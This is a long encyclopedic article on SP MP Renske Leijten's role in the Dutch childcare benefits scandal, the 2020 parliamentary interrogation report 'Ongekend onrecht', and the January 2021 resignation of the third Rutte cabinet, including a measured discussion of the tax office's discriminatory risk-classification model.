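# Renske Leijten, the "Ongekend onrecht" report and the resignation of the third Rutte cabinet

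## The benefits scandal and the road to a parliamentary interrogation, up to July 2020

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax office for years wrongly reclaimed childcare allowance from thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Prime minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021. Four weeks earlier, a parliamentary committee had published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), its report on what ministers and senior officials had known.

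Renske Leijten sat in the House of Representatives for the Socialist Party (SP), a left-wing opposition party, from 2006 to 2023. She was one of the MPs who pressed the government hardest over the affair, and she sat on the eight-member committee that wrote the report. Much of the evidence on the earlier years comes from the English edition of that report, the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), so Leijten helped write the source for some events in which she took part.

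### How a small error became a large debt

Childcare allowance is a state payment towards the cost of childcare, which parents have been able to claim since 2005. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the rules. The benefits department of the tax office pays the money in advance and checks the claim afterwards. The amount depends on income and the cost of the childcare, and parents must pay part of the bill themselves (the "personal contribution"). Until 2011 the department's computer system was so poor that staff could check claims only in retrospect, sometimes five years after the award. By then the money had long since gone to the childcare provider.

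The law gave officials no general way to spare a parent from an absurd result. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills and is the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits department had to operate mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt it. MPs drafted an amendment to add such a clause, but the House never voted on it.

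The all-or-nothing approach came from the tax office. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who had paid no personal contribution. The State Advocate recommended lowering the allowance and assessing each case individually, though he called the strict reading "arguable". The tax office chose the strict reading without putting the choice to politicians, then went to court to get it confirmed. The Council of State sided with the tax office until October 2019. Meanwhile, officials had extended the practice from unpaid contributions to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

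A parent who owed the tax office money could normally ask for a personal repayment plan, under which she paid what she could afford for two years. After that the tax office demanded no further payments, although for another three years it could deduct the remaining debt from her benefits and tax rebates. If officials thought the debt probably came from malice or gross negligence, they refused the plan. She then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and if she fell behind, the tax office could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Debt counsellors could also turn her away because she had been labelled malicious or grossly negligent.

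A hypothetical parent who received €12,000 in allowances in a year but left €300 of her own contribution unpaid would owe the full €12,000 under the all-or-nothing approach. With the malice/gross negligence label, she would have to repay it at €500 a month for 24 months. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution in such cases, which would have reduced her debt to €300. Eric Wiebes, then state secretary for Finance (a junior minister responsible to parliament for part of the ministry's work), supported the idea, but officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the law, and the proposal went no further. The system hit poor families hardest because they received the largest allowances and therefore incurred the largest debts.

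Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office put the label on some 25,000 to 35,000 people. It later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had never told the parent the grounds. An official memo from February 2016, which reached the House in late November 2020, contained one likely explanation. It set out a proposal to label every parent who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance by default, without any check, so that officials could quickly clear 7,000 requests for personal repayment plans. When the committee reported that December, it did not yet know what had become of the proposal.

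### Groups under suspicion, and a model that picked applications

In the spring of 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare allowances through fake addresses. The already strong political pressure to stamp out benefit fraud rose sharply. That summer the tax office set up the CAF team, whose Dutch name means "combined team for tackling facilitators", to go after people who organised large-scale fraud. The Ministry of Finance also drew up a business case that gave the benefits department €25 million for extra checks. The department had to earn that sum back every year by reducing incorrect awards, so its managers had a financial reason to find errors.

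When the team suspected a childcare organisation, officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before anyone had looked at a single family, and then checked the paperwork. In CAF 11, the best-known case, about 300 families lost their allowance, and the tax office continued to treat them as a group even after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation. Senior officials knew that innocent parents would be affected. In 2015 they noted that they should involve politicians in the "dilemma" of an approach in which 80% of parents were supposedly in the wrong and 20% in the right. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared from it. The committee noted in the House of Representatives report that nobody ever produced figures to support the 80/20 split.

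The tax office used a self-learning risk-classification model to select individual applications for a manual check by officials, who could demand more documents. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found improper and discriminatory processing in the model, at least between March 2016 and October 2018, because the tax office had used applicants' nationality for the citizenship indicator.

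In the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) debate of 27 May 2020, Eppo Bruins, an MP for the small coalition party ChristenUnie, also warned that self-learning algorithms tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies (Tweede Kamer, *Stopzetten kinderopvangtoeslag*, verbatim record, 2020). If the tax office counted every missing signature as an incorrect application, its model would have learned to flag more people of the kind who miss signatures. But it is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. The CAF cases started from suspicions about childcare organisations, and when the House later set up its own investigation, it excluded risk profiles that included nationality from the committee's remit.

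### Outsiders first, then the hotline and the black book

People outside parliament did much to expose the scandal. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the parents, was among those whose complaints led the National Ombudsman to investigate CAF 11. In his August 2017 report on 232 families, the Ombudsman concluded that the tax office had put them in an impossible position, and he recommended apologies and compensation. Five months earlier, the tax office's managers had set aside the Palmen memorandum, internal legal advice to the same effect. In September, Wiebes told the House that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. Leijten published a book about González Pérez in 2024.

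Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking questions, which pushed the tax office to re-examine the grounds for CAF 11. On 4 June 2019 Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, learned that those grounds were too weak. He now wanted to compensate the CAF 11 parents but did not pay them immediately, because the cabinet had just asked an outside committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner for advice and hoped that a respected outsider would settle the argument.

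In the House, Leijten's closest ally was Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democratic CDA, which was part of the coalition that Snel served. In May 2020, Henk Nijboer of the Labour Party named Leijten, Omtzigt and Farid Azarkan of the party Denk as the MPs who had raised the alarm. All three took part in a committee debate with Snel after his letters of 2 July 2019 about an audit of a shared drive labelled "FIOD-CAF" (the FIOD is the tax investigation service) (Tweede Kamer, 2019). In *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, Leijten (2019) had already asked Snel on 1 July whether he respected an MP's right to request information and, if so, why he would not tell her who had given the auditors their follow-up instructions on the CAF 11 documents.

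Two weeks later she sent more questions, this time about the expectation that many more parents had wrongly lost their allowance than previously thought. They appear with the answers as Leijten and Snel (2019), under the same title. Leijten reminded Snel of a promise he had made in a debate on 21 March. He had said that month that he would have the government's audit service look at other CAF cases, but the service did not start until September. His answers arrived on 24 September, ten weeks after she had sent the questions.

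That same summer Leijten opened a hotline for parents. She told the House the following year that she had very quickly seen that the trouble reached far beyond the CAF cases, and that the people who were ruined had always been given the malice/gross negligence label. Reports to the hotline were used in written questions. One long list, printed by the Tweede Kamer (2019), included questions about who had ordered the unlawful stoppages in CAF 11, why the tax office had gone on litigating after the Ombudsman's report, and whether the label had caused parents to lose their repayment plans.

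At the end of August 2019 the SP presented the complaints in a "black book" compiled with BOinK, an association of parents with children in childcare, and a taxpayers' union. Leijten also used it to raise individual cases. The Tweede Kamer (2019) papers, which cite the black book, include her questions about a family in which one partner was unfit for work and had an official referral to a daytime activity programme. The tax office did not accept that this partner was away from home during the day. Leijten asked why the rules made an exception for a partner on a training course but not for one in this situation.

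The committee thought the black book had mattered. By its account, Snel and his senior officials learned in detail how the tax office used the label only after the SP had presented its cases, the media had reported on them, and the House's finance committee had demanded information on 24 October 2019. Leijten co-wrote that account, which is a reason for some care, and the black book is only one of the three steps it lists. But the dates are consistent with it, since Snel received two memoranda on the subject around the end of October and the start of November. He read in them that about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan had failed because of the label, often without a second official looking at the decision. A common ground was that the parent had been late in reporting that the childcare had stopped. In March 2020 the cabinet replied to the black book in the same letter as to Donner's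 final report and the audit service's study (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

Snel had agreed in the summer that the tax office could continue forced recovery from parents in the other CAF cases. He suspended it in early November because the House insisted. Later that month, MPs' questions printed by the Tweede Kamer (2019) cited new reports to the SP hotline that the tax office was still taking money out of some parents' wages.

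### Donner's finding and Snel's resignation

Donner's committee published its interim advice on 14 November 2019. It found "institutional bias" in the group approach to CAF 11. Azarkan later explained the phrase as having your verdict ready before you know the facts. By 24 December, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation.

Donner's final advice, in March 2020, led the cabinet to sort the other parents into two main groups. Those whom the tax office had treated with bias would get their money back plus damages. Those who had suffered only from the harshness of the law would get their money back with interest. Leijten objected that the label cut across these groups. She said Snel had promised her that Donner would examine the label, and Donner had not done so. He had told MPs that he assumed parents outside the fraud investigations had enjoyed normal legal protection, but in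 her view the label removed that protection. Edgar Mulder of the right-wing PVV objected that Donner had been vice-president of the Council of State from 2012 to 2018, while that court was upholding the tax office's line.

Snel resigned on 18 December 2019, two weeks after a debate in which MPs began to call for an investigation of their own. Alexandra van Huffelen took over the benefits portfolio. In May 2020 she told the House that her mere presence there had something to do with the political consequences of the affair.

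Leijten kept pressing the new state secretary, Van Huffelen. On 20 February 2020 she tabled a motion on access to the papers of the ministerial anti-fraud committee, a group of cabinet members chaired by Rutte from 2013. During question time on 19 May, she asked about the investigation into a whistleblower's report from inside the tax office (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2020). That same day Van Huffelen filed a criminal complaint against the tax office on suspicion of discrimination and of extortion by officials.

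### Three versions of one motion

The House's most powerful means of investigating the government is a full parliamentary inquiry. A parliamentary interrogation is shorter and narrower, though its witnesses also testify under oath. The interrogation on the benefits scandal originated with Bart Snels, an MP for the green party GroenLinks, whose surname differs by one letter from the state secretary's.

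Snels (2019), in *Motie van het lid Snels*, proposed on 4 December 2019 that the House use an interrogation to find out how the institutional bias had arisen, with particular attention to "the role of the House and the cabinet". He wanted to wait for the audit service, the data protection authority and Donner to report first. Van Otterloo (2019), in *Motie van het lid Van Otterloo*, also asked for an interrogation that day, on behalf of the pensioners' party 50PLUS. Snels deferred his motion.

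He returned to it on 27 May 2020, arguing that all the investigations so far had left out what ministers and top officials had known and decided, and that the House could get answers only by questioning them. He said the interrogation could be short and quick, with a limited group of witnesses. Leijten went further in her opening speech, saying that the House had to hold a full parliamentary inquiry and that she could not understand why there was no support for one.

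In *Motie van het lid Snels*, Snels (2020) again asked for an interrogation that would examine "the role of the House and the cabinet". Six days later he replaced it with *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Snels* (Snels, 2020), in which he asked the House to hear ministers and senior officials about political decision-making on fraud policy, from roughly the time when the CAF method became part of it. He also asked for arrangements with the public prosecutors so that the interrogation would not interfere with their work. He removed the reference to the role of the House, and the new text gives no reason for this.

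It was a loss, because in the debate of 27 May several MPs had been frank about their own part. Nijboer recalled repeated debates in which the House had asked only for tougher rules. Steven van Weyenberg of the liberal party D66 blamed himself for trusting the Council of State for too long. Omtzigt had tabled three amendments to soften the tightened benefits law, but he admitted that none of them addressed the all-or-nothing approach. According to Nijboer, the House had passed that law unanimously, which would mean the SP had voted for it too. On 2 June the House unanimously adopted Snels's amended motion (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Stopzetten kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020).

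### What Leijten asked for herself

Her own motions that day were about the label. Leijten (2020), in *Motie van het lid Leijten*, asked the government to send the House its study of how the tax office had used the label, "as soon as possible" and with all the underlying internal documents. In the second half of the debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Stopzetten kinderopvangtoeslag*, Van Huffelen advised the House to vote against the motion because the study was unfinished and the motion, in her view, mixed up two things. She promised to share the study when it was ready but was much vaguer about the underlying documents. Leijten took this as a promise of both, said it was odd to advise against something and then agree to it, and withdrew the motion.

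The other motion had ten co-signatories, from the governing parties as well as the opposition. In *Motie van het lid Leijten c.s.*, Leijten, Van Otterloo and colleagues (2020) started from the principle that a person is innocent until proven otherwise, but asked only that the tax office always tell parents with the label what it suspected them of, so that they could defend themselves. Van Huffelen left the decision to the House. She said she would gladly comply where the reason was known, but that in some cases nobody could find it any more. Omtzigt asked whether the government realised what it was saying, since these parents had lost wages, cars and homes and the state could not reconstruct why. The House adopted the motion unanimously on 2 June.

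The House rejected a motion by Nijboer and Leijten to compensate all parents by 1 September 2020, which Van Huffelen had called unworkable. It also rejected a motion by Azarkan, co-signed by Leijten, that would have given parents the benefit of the doubt where the tax office had lost their files. About 700 parents had asked for their files and 41 had received them, since each file took about 400 hours to put together. Leijten's February motion on the ministerial committee did not come to a vote, although she had asked for one.

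She had more success two weeks later, when the House amended the bill on redress for parents. Her first proposal would have opened the full compensation scheme to every parent whose label the tax office could not justify. She withdrew it and proposed instead a fixed payment of 30% of the sum reclaimed for parents who had wrongly been refused a personal repayment plan because of the label. The tax office bore the burden of proof and could not look for new evidence, and any doubt counted in the parent's favour. The parent in the illustration above would receive €3,600, unless she already qualified for full compensation for the same year. On 18 June 2020 the House unanimously adopted this proposal and her amendment to give parents their own advisory panel, according to the Eerste Kamer (Dutch Senate) summary *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2020).

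During the debate on the bill, Leijten had also asked about an internal note on the label, dated 5 November 2019, nine days before Donner's interim advice. Van Huffelen confirmed in a letter, *Notitie opzet/grove schuld* (Belastingdienst, 2020), that the note had not gone to Donner's committee. On 2 July the House set up the interrogation committee, and Leijten became one of its eight members.

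## Leijten on the interrogation committee and its report, July to December 2020

Leijten sat on the interrogation committee and co-authored its report, *Ongekend onrecht*. She was the only one of the three MPs whom Nijboer had credited with raising the alarm to serve on the committee. In November 2020 she was present when Snel, to whom she had sent many questions the year before, testified under oath, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van dhr. Snel* (2020).

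Chris van Dam (CDA) chaired the committee, and Attje Kuiken of the Labour Party (PvdA) was vice-chair. The other members were Jeroen van Wijngaarden (VVD, Rutte's liberal party), Salima Belhaj (D66), Tom van der Lee (GroenLinks), Roy van Aalst (PVV), Leijten (SP) and Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen (independent). Van Dam, Van Wijngaarden and Belhaj belonged to governing parties. Leijten had a stake in the outcome, but so did Van Wijngaarden and Kuiken, who had to help investigate their own party leaders, Rutte and Lodewijk Asscher. The committee's mixed membership makes it hard to dismiss the report as a continuation of Leijten's campaign, though it doesn't make her a neutral author.

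### A short investigation with a narrow remit

The House took the committee's instructions from *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), a proposal by a small group of MPs. The instructions contained four questions. How much did ministers know about the anti-fraud methods and the harm to parents, and did they start or approve those methods? How did ministers and senior officials deal with the 80/20 approach, the malice/gross negligence label and the all-or-nothing approach? Why did the government continue the policy, and why did it not compensate parents sooner? What lessons did the witnesses draw?

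The investigation covered the period from 2013 to Donner's interim advice in November 2019, as well as the earlier origins of the all-or-nothing approach. The committee had to finish before the Christmas recess. The MPs expected about twenty hearings and budgeted €300,000.

The MPs wanted the committee to be able to demand documents from the start as well as hear witnesses, though they acknowledged that this departed from the House's provisional rules for interrogations. They limited the power to demand documents to two subjects: the ministerial anti-fraud committee, which had met eleven times between September 2013 and June 2015, and the political response to the Ombudsman's 2017 report. The committee had to go back to the House for anything else. It also asked only for papers that had reached a deputy director general or someone more senior.

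Much of the affair therefore fell outside the committee's task. It did not investigate the tax office's blacklists or its use of risk profiles that included nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority had already examined. It also left aside the role of lower officials and the compensation of parents after November 2019. It could mention the House's role where this had been prominent, but could not investigate it. A minority of the MPs who drafted the proposal had wanted the committee to be able to question current and former MPs about their work as lawmakers, a wish recorded only in a footnote. Leijten, who had asked for a full parliamentary inquiry in May, was now working within a much smaller investigation.

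### Leijten's questions to the benefits director

The public hearings ran from 16 to 26 November 2020, with officials mostly in the first week and politicians in the second. Two members usually led the questioning, and a third could ask questions at the end. Leijten was the third questioner on 18 November, when the committee heard Gerard Blankestijn, who had run the benefits department from September 2011 to December 2018. Two days later Van Dam named her and Belhaj as the questioners of Manon Leijten (no relation), the most senior official at the Ministry of Finance from 2013 until early 2020.

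Belhaj opened that second hearing, and one answer to her shows how a warning could reach the top of a ministry and go no further. Manon Leijten had received a copy of the November 2014 memo in which tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van mw. Leijten* (2020), she testified that she had thought it a serious matter and that it was going on to the state secretary, adding, "And, yes, there it stops." She said she had seen nothing useful to add because the director general and the responsible politician were both dealing with it.

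Nine days before his hearing, Blankestijn (2020) wrote in *Schriftelijke verklaring van G.H. Blankestijn* that he regretted the large repayments that had pushed families into poverty. At the hearing he said he had found the all-or-nothing approach far too harsh as early as 2011, when he saw what it would do to the parents in De Appelbloesem, an earlier case involving about 2,000 families. He had asked whether the tax office could reclaim only the unpaid contribution. Colleagues told him that the Ministry of Social Affairs wanted it this way and that the courts agreed.

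Leijten pressed Blankestijn on the part of the policy for which he could not blame another ministry. He had told Kuiken that the tax office had applied the malice/gross negligence label about 600 times. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van dhr. Blankestijn* (2020), Leijten called this inexplicable, because in November 2019 the tax office had halted recovery for 8,500 people with the label and was still counting. Blankestijn replied that he had meant the CAF cases. When Leijten asked whether the working instruction on the label had applied to those cases or to all benefits, he said it had applied to all benefits.

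She then described how a parent would have experienced it. A computer produced a letter, stamped with the director's signature, that demanded €35,000 and accused the parent of deliberately breaking the law. The parent would contest the €35,000 without realising that she also had to contest the accusation. If she phoned the tax office, staff were supposed to brush her off as a suspected fraudster. Blankestijn said he had read about that practice but had not known of it at the time. Asked whether he thought this was a proper way to protect people's rights, he answered "No!"

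Kuiken had said earlier in the same hearing that the tax office's decisions did not mention the label, which does not quite fit Leijten's imaginary letter. If Kuiken was right, parents were even worse off than in Leijten's version, because they could not contest an accusation they had not been told about. Blankestijn could not explain why the tax office had failed to tell parents they could object.

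Leijten finally challenged his expression of regret. She called it "a bit hypocritical" to lament a law made by Social Affairs when his own department had devised the label. She asked which article of the Childcare Act had hurt parents, and he did not know it by heart. She told him that it was article 1.7, which requires parents to show that they have paid for childcare, and that nothing in it took away a whole year's allowance over a missing signature. He answered that the courts had upheld other requirements too. Although the blacklists were outside the committee's remit, she asked whether the Council of State had also said that parents with the label should go on one. He conceded that it had not, and she pointed out that his department's instructions had required it. He also agreed with her that the group approach had been the tax office's policy and not that of Social Affairs.

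Leijten used many of these questions to make arguments, and she often supplied the answer herself. Her questioning still led Blankestijn to admit on the record that the tax office had chosen parts of the hard line on its own. He denied that his managers had dismissed a March 2017 Council of State ruling and told the committee to read it again. He described the department, which made eight million payments a month and had 43 variables that could affect an entitlement, as a "factory" that would need a hardship clause and a different kind of staff to treat people individually.

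### How the Palmen memorandum surfaced

Leijten had begun by asking Blankestijn about an email. On the evening of 13 March 2017, he had received the memorandum in which Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in his department, advised compensating the CAF 11 parents. He replied that the management team would discuss it the next day, when it was meeting at an inn in the village of Deil. Leijten asked what the team had discussed there, and whether it had talked about how the department could stop the allowances of 300 people without a proper legal basis, or about those people's legal protection. Blankestijn said they had not discussed the substance of the memo at all, but had left it to his deputy and a small group, who worked on it for weeks.

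The advice did not reach Wiebes, the state secretary. A note sent to him in Blankestijn's name on 9 August 2017, the day the Ombudsman's report came out, left out Palmen's recommendations and her criticism of the stopped allowances. When Kuiken asked why, Blankestijn said his department had weighed both points and started to explain its unfavourable view of them. Kuiken concluded that he had left them out on purpose. DutchNews' article *Renske Leijten*, based on a December 2020 interview with the MP, adds that Palmen moved to another department and that managers quietly wound up her team.

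The House kept asking for information, and the memo surfaced in the autumn of 2020. The committee made a supplementary demand for it and called Palmen as a witness. The government at first withheld the most important parts from the House, and sent the full text only after its legal advice had been read aloud at a public hearing.

Leijten asked why officials had not found the memo earlier, when they were searching their files for freedom of information requests. "They searched badly," Blankestijn said. He said the memo belonged in the archive with the minutes of the management meetings, and that nobody had asked the people who were there. He had moved to another part of the tax office in 2018, and nobody had asked him either. He left that question to his successor, Agaath Cleyndert, who testified the same evening.

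His answer suggests carelessness, but as a former director he had reasons to prefer that explanation. Rutte later promised the House an independent investigation. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), which resulted from it, gives a timeline of who had received the memo between March 2017 and November 2020.

### What the committee found

The committee presented its report on 17 December 2020. It answered the four questions but put two broader findings first: the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government's supply of information was inadequate.

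The first finding centres on the principle that those who make and carry out laws should take account of people's individual interests as far as possible. The tax office had failed to do so when it treated the allowance as a mass process, acted against groups, reclaimed the allowance for whole years and applied the label. The committee also judged that Social Affairs had fallen far short in its responsibility for the policy. The cabinet and parliament, as lawmakers, had passed legislation with no hardship clause and paid far too little attention to proportionality, the principle that a measure should not be harsher than its purpose justifies. The English edition calls that legislation "highly inflexible", while the Dutch original, the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), calls it *spijkerhard*, "hard as nails".

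The committee wrote that the administrative courts had contributed too, by upholding for years a harshness that the law did not require and explaining away the principles of good administration meant to protect people in need. How far that excuses the tax office is open to dispute. The law professor Marseille testified that judges would have accepted a milder practice, such as a 10% cut in the allowance for a parent who could not account for 10% of her contribution. Another professor, Sjoerd Zijlstra, was more doubtful in a paper for the committee. He thought the tax office had almost no legal room to be lenient once the Council of State had ruled, and that the judges were unlikely to have changed course earlier if it had tried. But the tax office had settled on the strict reading before it went to court for approval, so the rulings cannot explain the original choice.

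On the ministers, the committee found that most had seen individual cases without grasping the scale:

- **Rutte** helped to set the hard line as chair of the ministerial anti-fraud committee, though that committee did not specifically discuss the tax office's methods. He knew of the problems with childcare allowance from May 2019 at the latest.
- **Asscher**, minister of Social Affairs until 2017, read in early 2013 that the De Appelbloesem parents had to repay large sums and asked nothing further. Letters from victims reached him in December 2013 and June 2014. In late 2014 he learned of the tax office's worries about the all-or-nothing approach, but not how many parents it affected.
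- **Wiebes** asked questions about that approach in late 2014 and then let the matter drop. He learned how badly the tax office had treated the CAF 11 parents from the Ombudsman's report in August 2017.
- **Snel** knew the contents of that report soon after he took office in October 2017, but regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case. He began to doubt this in March 2019, and in early June he understood that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters.
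- **Wopke Hoekstra**, the minister of Finance, knew from May 2019 at the latest and became more involved from then on.

Some of this rests on the ministers' own testimony. Wiebes said he could not remember anyone telling him about the 80/20 dilemma. In September 2017 he had assured the House that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he now called "idiotic". Several ministers complained that the tax office kept politically sensitive information from them. Wiebes and his predecessor, Weekers, spoke of a "layer of loam" between the work floor and the top. The committee accepted that officials had given few clear written warnings, but it faulted ministers for not asking probing questions.

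According to the tax news site Nextens, Rutte apologised at his hearing and called the affair "a terrible accident". The word "accident" is hard to reconcile with the committee's report, which lists ten points at which ministers or top officials could have decided otherwise, from the missing hardship clause to the wait for Donner in 2019. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020) said the short answer to the committee's assignment was that other choices could have prevented, reduced or repaired the damage.

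The committee called the injustice unprecedented because leading politicians and officials had taken so long to recognise its scale and seriousness, the tax office had released so little information, and the office's treatment of parents was out of all proportion to its accusations, most of which were wrong. The English edition is harsher than the Dutch on the first point. It says that "nobody" at the top recognised the seriousness or took responsibility, whereas the Dutch says that there had for too long been a lack of people who did.

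### The documents that came late

The committee could not be sure its reconstruction was complete. On 14 July it had demanded papers from eight ministries by 1 September. The Ministry of Finance delivered six folders on that date, fourteen on 15 September and ten on 1 October. Another small batch arrived on 10 November, six days before the first hearing. Social Affairs delivered much of its material on 1 October, after the committee had written again to ask for missing comments by ministers and officials. Rutte's ministry could find no comments by him on the documents it supplied, and he testified that almost everything there was done verbally.

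On 10 and 17 November the Ministry of Finance published more documents, without warning the committee, in response to freedom of information requests made in the summer. A week before the report came out, officials informally passed on papers with handwritten comments by the state secretary. The committee had asked for such comments in July, but the ministry had sent it the same papers without them.

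In the House of Representatives report, the committee therefore wrote that it "cannot assume" it had received everything it requested, and that its account might have gaps. Its caution proved justified in 2026, when it emerged that nobody had searched a closed store of tax office files for it. The uncertainty matters most for the findings about what ministers did not know, because a single missing memo could overturn such a finding.

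### What Leijten said that week

Just before the report came out, Leijten told DutchNews, "I don't think anyone in the government will be happy with this report." She went further than her committee had, saying that warnings had been "deliberately ignored and filed away". She had good evidence that warnings were deliberately ignored, since Blankestijn's managers had read Palmen's advice and chosen not to follow it. It was harder to show that someone had deliberately made the memo disappear, and Blankestijn had given a simpler explanation under oath.

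She also said that the Donner committee, like other attempts at a solution, had sought an outcome that suited the government rather than the parents. Officials had worried about precedents, the cost and the number of parents who might come forward. The interrogation committee found that fear of setting an expensive precedent had delayed compensation, which partly supports her claim. But it also found that the immediate cost of paying the CAF 11 parents had not been an obstacle, and that the cabinet had turned to Donner partly in the hope that parents would trust an outside committee more than the ministry.

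Leijten considered it "evident" that there had been discrimination based on where people lived and what they earned, as well as on dual nationality, and she saw an element of racism in it. She could cite the Data Protection Authority on nationality, but the rest was her own judgement on a subject her committee had not been allowed to investigate. She still wanted a full parliamentary inquiry, because every investigation so far had been limited in scope and, in her view, designed to minimise liability. She also wanted ministers to take political responsibility, and argued that Snel's resignation did not count because he had left over a loss of support in the House.

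### Did an algorithm bring down the cabinet?

"Ongekend onrecht" gives the risk-classification model only a few lines, which repeat the Data Protection Authority's finding. The committee did not investigate the model itself, and the model is not among the ten missed chances to change course that the report lists. The cabinet resigned over this report, but it gives little support to the common claim that an algorithm brought down the Dutch government.

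The timing also weakens the claim. The all-or-nothing approach began two years before the computer system that made large-scale advance checks possible, and the CAF cases began with officials' own suspicions. Computers did play a part in the label, as Leijten's questions about automatic letters showed, but officials had written the instructions for those letters.

The model may still have harmed parents. When it selected a parent for a manual check, that check could end in a demand to repay a whole year's allowance, so if the selection was discriminatory, the risk of facing such a demand was too. The committee did not set out to count how many parents got into trouble this way.

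## The cabinet's resignation and its aftermath, December 2020 to spring 2021

The cabinet took four weeks to decide what to do about *Ongekend onrecht*. In December it promised to pay the wronged parents €30,000 each by early May. The tax office then knew of about 9,000 of them and expected to find many more, and Van Huffelen thought the sum would be enough for roughly half of them, according to Nextens. Ministers planned to meet again on 3 January at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, where they would also discuss whether anyone should take political responsibility.

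The four governing parties (VVD, CDA, D66 and ChristenUnie) faced an election on 17 March, and most of their voters wanted the cabinet to stay. The wider public was split. Linda's *Vertrek Lodewijk Asscher vergroot kans aftreden kabinet* reported a poll of 30,000 members of a television programme's panel, in which 48% favoured resignation and 46% did not. Klaas Dijkhoff, who led the VVD in the House, said on the radio in early January that resigning just before an election would be "a gesture of highly symbolic value". Wynia's Week's *Vallen, met zijn allen. Als iedereen valt, valt bijna niemand* later criticised him for this remark.

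Lodewijk Asscher, the former minister of Social Affairs, was the first to step down, although his Labour Party was now in opposition. On 14 January he announced in a Facebook video that he would neither lead the party into the election nor stand as a candidate, because the discussion about his role was getting in the way of a good result (NL Times, *Asscher steps back as Labour leader in upcoming election*, 2021). His departure made it harder for the cabinet to stay. The governing parties insisted that they would base their decision on the substance, but many of those involved admitted to Linda that political calculation, including about the coming election, played a serious part.

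### What the cabinet gave as its reasons

The cabinet resigned the next day. In his letter to the King, Rutte (2021) wrote that the committee's report gave a sobering picture of serious failings by the legislature, the ministries, the courts and the cabinet. Ministers had discussed it several times and jointly concluded that they must draw "the most far-reaching political conclusion". Rutte blamed no individual minister in the letter and named only one, Eric Wiebes, by then minister of Economic Affairs, because Wiebes had asked to leave that same day.

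Rutte was more specific at his press conference, where he said that the state had criminalised innocent people and destroyed their lives, and that parliament had received incorrect and incomplete information. He said the decision to resign was unanimous. Four days later he told the House that if a whole system had failed, its members could only take responsibility together (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president over het aftreden van het kabinet*). This reasoning follows the committee's finding that every branch of the state had contributed, but it also meant that no minister had to answer for a particular decision.

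The cabinet's written response ran to 26 pages, with annexes on the flat payment, on measures at the tax office and on the budget (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*). In it, the cabinet promised a new benefits system, a state commission on discrimination by the government and more openness about decisions. The promise of openness was the most concrete, as the cabinet would publish the internal notes behind ministers' decisions with every paper it sent to parliament, and would no longer remove officials' personal views from them. In a poll for Lubbe's *Aftreden kabinet Rutte III* (2021), 64% of respondents had little faith that the measures would help, and dozens wrote some version of "seeing is believing".

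The €30,000 was a fixed sum, so the tax office did not have to calculate each parent's loss before paying. The hypothetical parent who had to repay €12,000 would receive €18,000 more than that. Kristie Rongen, a mother of three from Lelystad, told DutchNews.nl for *The childcare benefits scandal* that her debts had reached €92,000, so the payment would cover less than a third of them. The government explained in later answers published by the Tweede Kamer that the payment did not replace compensation for actual losses, so parents in her position could ask for more. At the time the cabinet had set aside €500 million. Payments to 10,000 families would use €300 million of that, leaving limited money for larger claims or for parents who had yet to come forward.

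The parents disagreed about whether the cabinet should resign. Rongen belonged to a group of 20 families who had begun a case accusing five senior politicians of criminal negligence, and she wanted Rutte to leave and never return. Wendy van Hofwegen, who had lost her childcare business, thought the ministers should stay and clear up the mess instead of "sitting on their sofas with severance pay".

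### What the resignation changed

Apart from Wiebes, the ministers stayed in office as a caretaker cabinet. Rutte told the House that such a cabinet should be restrained in making new policy and laws, and that MPs would decide which proposals they would consider. He expected to continue managing the pandemic and helping the parents. Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law, saw no obstacle to the pandemic work because a caretaker cabinet must be able to handle an emergency, Leiden University reported in *'Rutte cannot fully hide behind indirect responsibility'* (2021).

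The election date remained 17 March, and Rutte stayed on as the VVD's lead candidate. He said he had not considered giving up the leadership and that the choice lay with his party and ultimately the voters. The VVD came first again in the election.

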